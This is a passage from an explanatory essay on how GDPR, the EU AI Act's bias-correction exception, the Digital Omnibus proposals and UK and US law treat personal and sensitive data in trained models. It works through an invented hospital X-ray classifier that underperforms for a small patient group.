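It is also unclear whether being able to detect that someone's data was used in training makes a model personal data. The opinion's two conditions concern extracting or obtaining personal data, and an attacker who runs a membership test already has the patient's X-ray. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks developers should test for, without saying that a successful attack makes the model personal data. The 2026 draft goes further by treating membership as something an attacker can infer about a person, and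 gives the example of a dataset revealing that someone belongs to a rowing club. But the EDPB counts an inference only if it could affect the person's rights or interests.

Whether membership meets that condition depends on the dataset. Knowing that someone was in the training data reveals far more if everyone in it had cancer. One classifier could therefore count as personal data while another with the same level of exposure counts as anonymous.

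To decide whether an inference depends on a particular person, the EDPB's draft suggests producing the data, or the model, once with that person's records and once without them. This closely resembles Feldman's definition of memorization. An inference relies on the person's data if it works only when their records are included, and comes from knowledge about the population if it works equally well without them. The depression diagnoses in Stibbe and colleagues' test would not count as relying on a particular person's data, because the model produced them about as often for people outside the training data. A model's ability to recognize race from an X-ray would not count either, as long as it doesn't depend on any one patient.

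A model is most likely to fail the test because of its most exposed patients, who come disproportionately from certain small groups. Adding patients to close the subgroup gap does little to reduce that exposure, so it might not change the classifier's legal status. Patient-level differential privacy would be strong evidence of anonymity, but it would lower accuracy on conditions that appear only once in the training data. The opinion singles out differential privacy as evidence but sets no maximum epsilon.

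The hospital could still legally keep a classifier that fails the test if it had a legal basis and an exemption for health data, secured the classifier and dealt with requests from patients. EU law can therefore allow a model to retain a few people's data in order to diagnose others like them, but its developer has to justify it.

### Models trained unlawfully

A developer may also have had no right to use the data. In that case, the EDPB says authorities can fine it, restrict use of the data, or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If erasing part isn't possible, they can order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both. The measure must be proportionate to the risk, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data and the cost of complying. An authority can consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

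The effect of a developer's breach on later use of a model depends on who uses the model and whether it is anonymous. If the developer keeps using a model that contains personal data, the breach may make that use unlawful too. If another organization uses it, that organization has to check whether the developer broke the law, for instance whether an authority or court has found a breach. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk. Hamburg's regulator places no such duty on users of language models. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* warns that such checks would take considerable effort.

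If a model is anonymous, the EDPB thinks that unlawful use of personal data in training should not affect the model's later use, though authorities can still act against the training. This gives developers a reason to make models anonymous, but it could also let a company profit from data it had no right to use. The opinion gives authorities a lot of discretion, so two of them could treat the same model differently.

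The hospital could face this problem if it bought 1,800 group B records from a company that had collected them without a legal basis. An authority could order the hospital to retrain its classifier without them, and the classifier would lose whatever accuracy the records had added for group B.

### United States: AI systems as a format, and deletion as a penalty

AB 1008, which took effect in January 2025, amended California's consumer privacy law to state that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that can output personal information. If a company's model can output someone's personal information, that person's rights, including the right to deletion, may extend to the model.

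The phrase "capable of outputting" in California's law fits a chatbot that can reproduce an address better than a classifier that returns a score. A membership inference attack on the classifier can suggest that a record was in its training data, but it doesn't extract the record. The law also exempts much of the medical information that other health privacy laws cover, so it would probably not apply to the hospital's classifier.

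The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has approached models differently. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and uses deletion to take away what a company gained by breaking the law:

- In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to destroy data it had obtained deceptively from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from the data.
- In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models trained on users' photos.
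- In 2022 it reached a settlement requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built with data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

The FTC didn't have to show that these models memorized anyone's data. An order like this can therefore make a company delete a model that would count as anonymous in Europe. But the company must have broken the law, and an individual can't obtain such an order by asking for erasure.

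In a fourth case, the FTC said in 2023 that the facial recognition system used by Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, produced more false matches in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly White ones. The settlement barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

### The Digital Omnibus

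The European debate rests on a definition of personal data that may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, one amendment would have established that information isn't necessarily personal data just because someone could use it to identify a person.

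The Commission's proposal built on the idea that data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. It added that information doesn't become personal for an organization merely because a later recipient could identify someone. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, it does become personal if the organization is likely to pass it on. Under the Commission's text, a clinic that couldn't identify the hospital's patients might have treated the classifier as anonymous even if the clinic planned to share it with someone who could.

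The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the change in a joint opinion. White reports that the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Member states had opposed the change since February 2026.

On October 21, 2026, EU member states agreed on the Council's negotiating position, which keeps the existing definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position as a simplification of the rules. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that new wording would clarify pseudonymization, the practice of replacing names with codes.

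The Council still wants to make AI training easier. White reports that its position would let developers train models on sensitive data under new safeguards, and would clarify the legal basis for using personal data in training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), criticizes the position for weakening data protection and opening up personal data for training. If the position became law, the hospital might find it easier to train on group B's records, but the test for whether the resulting classifier is anonymous would stay the same.

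The European Parliament had not agreed on its own position as of October 22, 2026, and talks between the institutions can't begin until it does. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the amendments by their effect on privacy. The final text could still change the definition.

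## What sensitive data may a developer collect and keep in order to correct bias?

The invented hospital needs an exemption to use health data even if its classifier is anonymous, because it trains the classifier on patients' X-rays and diagnoses. If group B is an ethnic group, the hospital also needs an exemption to record who belongs to it. Since August 2026, EU law has allowed almost any organization that develops or uses AI to process such data to find and correct bias. The organization has to show that no other data would do, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. But the law doesn't mention what the trained model may have retained.

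### Enough data, but not more than necessary

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate as well as limited, so data minimization doesn't simply mean holding as little data as possible. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says that data is probably inadequate if it doesn't help an organization achieve its purpose, and that an organization may need to collect more than it first planned. The French authority, CNIL, accepts that developers may train on very large datasets if they select the data to avoid using personal data they don't need.

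Neither authority sets a minimum for small groups, but both judge the data against its purpose. A dataset with only 200 people from group B may be inadequate if the hospital wants to diagnose all its patients. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is more explicit about high-risk systems, such as those used in many medical devices or in hiring. According to the European Commission's explanatory page, *Article 10*, their datasets must be relevant and representative.

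The law also limits data to what is necessary. The EDPB asks whether using the data would achieve the purpose and whether a less intrusive way exists, considering the volume of data. A developer measuring a gap can calculate how much data is necessary. Suppose the classifier catches about 60% of the ill patients in group B. To measure that rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about 92 ill patients, or 460 group B patients if a fifth of them are ill. Measuring it to within 5 points takes about 1,840 group B patients. To justify the larger number, the hospital would have to explain why the extra precision matters.

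The hospital could add training records in steps and stop when accuracy for group B levels off. This would show roughly how many records it needs, but not whose records they must be. Ganesh and colleagues found that very different subsets of a dataset can work about equally well, so a developer can rarely show that it needs one particular person's data.

### The ban on special category data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special category data unless an exception applies. This category covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; data about health, sex life or sexual orientation; genetic data; and biometric data used to identify someone.

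Sex, age and insurance status are not on the Article 9 list. A bank can therefore check whether its credit model treats men and women equally without an Article 9 exception, but it needs one to compare ethnic groups. The hospital needs an exception for any comparison, because the X-rays and diagnoses are health data.

The ban in Article 9 also applies to guesses about people's ethnicity, because it covers data that reveals a person's origin. In its 2023 judgment against Meta, the Court of Justice held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A hospital that predicts which patients belong to group B would therefore probably need an exception even for its wrong guesses.

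Article 9 has ten exceptions. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023), in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, divide them into those based on consent and those for uses that EU or national law permits. The hospital might rely on the exceptions for medical care or scientific research, depending on national law. An employer that screens job applications usually can't use either.

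Consent is also difficult to rely on. It must be explicit and freely given, but an applicant may fear being rejected for refusing. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, which would distort any measurement of the gap. People can also withdraw their consent.

### Did the law need a new exception?

Before the AI Act, a company that wanted to test its software for ethnic discrimination often could not lawfully get the data it needed. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the GDPR prohibits using special category data for this purpose in many circumstances, and they set out arguments for and against a new exception.

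The argument for an exception starts with proxies, ordinary facts that stand in for a sensitive one. *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes an algorithm used by the Dutch education agency that relied on a student's age, type of education and distance from home. None of these is special category data, but together they can be closely related to ethnicity. To test whether combinations of them predict ethnicity, an auditor has to know the ethnicity of at least some students.

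The IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* summarizes the arguments against an exception that lets developers use sensitive data to correct bias. Storing sensitive data is itself a threat to privacy and can lead to stigma or discrimination. Organizations could use the exception as a pretext for collecting data they want for other reasons. And the methods for building fair AI are immature, so having the data doesn't guarantee a fairer system.

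Suleymanov and colleagues' audit supports the last objection, since none of the fairness corrections it covered reliably improved accuracy for underrepresented groups. But group labels for a limited test set do help developers measure a gap, so the objection is weaker against collecting those than against collecting labels for every training record.

*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) concludes that the AI Act has largely settled the question and that the GDPR also allows bias correction in some other situations. Both points fit the hospital's case, though it may already have a research exemption. The AI Act's exception matters more to organizations such as employers and lenders, which previously had few legal grounds besides consent.

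### The conditions for using sensitive data

The 2024 version of the AI Act put the exception in Article 10(5). Article 10 also requires providers of high-risk systems, the organizations that develop them, to examine their datasets for bias and take measures to correct it (van Bekkum, 2024, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). Without the exception, a provider could have been required to look for ethnic bias without being allowed to use the data that would reveal it.

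In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a and left its six conditions essentially unchanged. A provider must meet all six, as well as the ordinary requirements of the GDPR, and may use the data only as far as "strictly necessary". In 2023, the Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in the EU's law on police data as requiring a particularly rigorous assessment of necessity.

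**The provider must be unable to detect and correct the bias effectively with other data**, including synthetic or anonymized data. The hospital would therefore have to explain why methods that need no group labels fall short. Synthetic patients may still require sensitive data, since Moroianu and colleagues' image generator needed a race label for every real X-ray. The hospital could avoid using its own labels only if another institution had already built a suitable generator.

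The provider must put technical limits on reusing the data and apply state-of-the-art security and privacy measures. Pseudonymization is the only such measure the article names. It is unclear whether a regulator could also expect differential privacy. With only 10,000 patients, differential privacy could take away much of the accuracy that the hospital was trying to restore for group B.

**Controlled access.** Only authorized people who are bound to confidentiality may see the data, and the provider must document who gains access.

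Other parties may not receive or access the data, which makes small groups harder to help. For example, three hospitals with 200 group B patients each could not use the exception to combine their records. They could instead train a shared model while each hospital keeps its own data, although an attacker could still query the finished model. Read literally, this rule also prevents a provider from giving the labels to an outside auditor.

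The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. But it is hard to know whether a bias has been permanently corrected. In experiments by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, classifiers with small performance gaps between groups in Boston sometimes had large gaps elsewhere. If the hospital updates its classifier or starts to serve a different population, it may have to collect group labels again.

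**A written justification.** The provider's records must explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

The conditions cover all special category data a provider uses under this exception, not only group labels. If the hospital collected X-rays from 1,800 more group B patients and relied on this exception alone, it would have to delete the X-rays too. Records it holds under another exception, such as one for medical care, follow that exception's rules.

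### Who may use the exception since 2026

The exception in Article 10(5) was open only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organizations that use high-risk systems, which the AI Act calls deployers, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. All of them must meet the same six conditions and be looking for bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a doesn't require them to look for such bias.

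The EU reasons that harmful bias can also come from how an organization uses a system, or from systems that don't count as high-risk. Its example is software that scores applications for public permits and can keep some groups from getting them.

Article 9 of the GDPR, which the amendment didn't change, has an exception for uses that serve a substantial public interest, provided that an EU or national law permits them and contains suitable safeguards. Article 4a is meant to be such a law, and the EU designates bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest. Article 4a applies from August 2, 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, so providers can use it while preparing for the high-risk requirements, whose deadlines the same package postponed.

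A small clinic that uses the hospital's classifier can now collect group labels to check whether the classifier works equally well for the clinic's own patients. Under the 2024 version, the clinic would have needed another exemption. But the ban on transfers still prevents it from sending the labeled records to the hospital, which is the only party that can retrain the classifier. The clinic could send error rates for each group, as long as the rates don't identify anyone.

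Data-protection authorities accepted the wider exception but wanted strict limits on it. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended in January 2026 that sensitive data still be used only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the member states later restored the strict-necessity standard in their negotiating position. The final law also includes that standard.

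### Sensitive data collected by accident

Unlike the hospital, which collects health data on purpose, a company that trains a language model on web pages may unintentionally collect information about people's illnesses or religious beliefs. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that, on a strict reading, Article 9 would make training on such large collections permanently unlawful.

The European Commission therefore proposed another exception in the Digital Omnibus. The wording, which the dentists' association CED (2026) reproduces, would require developers to take measures to avoid collecting special category data. If they collect some anyway, they must remove it, or protect it if removal would take disproportionate effort.

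The position that member states agreed on October 21, 2026 keeps this approach. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it allows sensitive data only as an incidental residue in the training data. A company that finds any must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament doesn't expect to have its own position until February 2027.

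An earlier draft from June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), explains the limits in more detail. The exception wouldn't apply if the developer needed the sensitive data for its purpose, so the hospital couldn't rely on the exception to train on X-rays. For bias correction, the draft refers developers to the AI Act.

A broader clause in the same negotiations would confirm that developers can use ordinary personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest instead of consent, while people keep a right to object. The June draft lists detecting and removing bias among the benefits developers may count in their favor when weighing their interests against those of the people concerned.

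The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, opposes this clause. In *AI* (2026), it calls the clause "digital expropriation" and argues that under it, AI companies' profits would typically outweigh people's right to privacy. The clause would cover people who were never customers of an AI company, as well as data they entered decades ago. noyb also argues that the GDPR already requires the safeguards the member states added.

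KIberblick gives a less drastic reading, in which the clause would settle a legal dispute over whether developers can use this basis for AI training. It says a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. How much would change therefore depends on how strictly authorities and courts apply that test.

Some governments also objected. In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, a collection of member states' comments, Latvia warned that a sensitive-data exception for AI alone would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Bulgaria and Estonia raised the same concern about the clause on ordinary data. Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted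 against the final position, but according to KIberblick, Germany's main complaint was weak protection for trade secrets.

*Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of presentation slides, lists a request to clarify the scope of the exception for incidental sensitive data. The request appears to come from the opinion that data-protection authorities gave on the package in February 2026.

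Supporters argue mainly from competitiveness. Aura Salla, one of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the package, says that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. The other, Marina Kaljurand, rejects any compromise on data protection. Denmark complained that the member states had gone too far in restricting the use of data. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), it found it hard to see any real simplification for AI after the changes to the sensitive-data exception.

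### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK kept Article 9 when it left the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 already had an exception for monitoring equality. Organizations may use data on ethnic origin, religion or belief, health and sexual orientation if they need it to review whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment. They may not use it to make decisions about a particular person, or in a way likely to cause substantial damage or distress. They must stop using a person's data if that person objects in writing, and they need a policy that explains how long they keep the data.

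The British exception is looser than the EU one. A hospital using it doesn't have to show that synthetic data would fail, and the exception doesn't ban transfers or require deleting the data once the bias is corrected. The GDPR's general limits on how much data to keep, and for how long, still apply. The exception's wording covers measuring a gap more clearly than training a model to close it.

The United States has no general ban on using sensitive data. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets hospitals use patient records without consent to improve the quality of care, though they can usually use only the minimum necessary. This is probably one reason so many studies of racial gaps in medical imaging use American data.

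Rules in other sectors can be stricter. Federal rules require mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination. For most other loans, they bar lenders from asking about race unless the lender is voluntarily testing itself for discrimination. Some states, including Virginia and Colorado, require consent to use sensitive data but largely exempt medical records covered by HIPAA.

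### Deleting the dataset but keeping the model

The deletion rule in Article 4a applies to "the special categories of personal data", but the article doesn't mention models trained on them. This omission makes little difference if the hospital uses group labels only to check its classifier, because the classifier never trained on the labeled patients and deleting their records removes nearly all the sensitive data.

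If the hospital instead trains on X-rays from 1,800 additional group B patients and then deletes them, the classifier may still have memorized some of the images. Deletion protects these patients if the dataset is stolen, but it doesn't remove anything the classifier has memorized.

How the rule applies to the classifier may depend on whether the classifier is anonymous. If it is, the hospital meets the deletion condition by deleting the X-rays. If it isn't, a strict reading would require the hospital to delete the corrected classifier as soon as the correction succeeded, which would defeat the purpose of the exception. Publishing a classifier that isn't anonymous could also break the ban on giving other parties access to the data. The hospital might be able to keep the classifier under a medical or research exemption, but a lender that relied only on Article 4a would have no other ground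 for keeping its classifier.

No European authority appears to have settled this, and the EDPB's 2024 opinion left special category data aside. The June draft of the Omnibus comes closest, because it addresses sensitive data that a model has memorized. If removing the data would mean re-engineering the model, the developer could keep the model but would have to prevent the data from being used to produce outputs or disclosed to others. But that rule covers only data collected by accident. Even if it became law, a hospital that deliberately collected people's diagnoses to help an underserved group would not know what to do about traces of them in its model.

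Deleting the data also makes later problems harder to fix. If one of the 1,800 patients asked the hospital to remove her from the classifier, the hospital could not retrain it on the other 1,799, because their X-rays would be gone. It could retrain without any of them and lose the improvement for group B, or try an approximate unlearning method, though many of those also need the remaining data. Measuring how much information about these patients can be extracted from the classifier would also be much harder, since the usual tests require their records. The hospital should run those tests before it deletes the data and keep only results that identify nobody.
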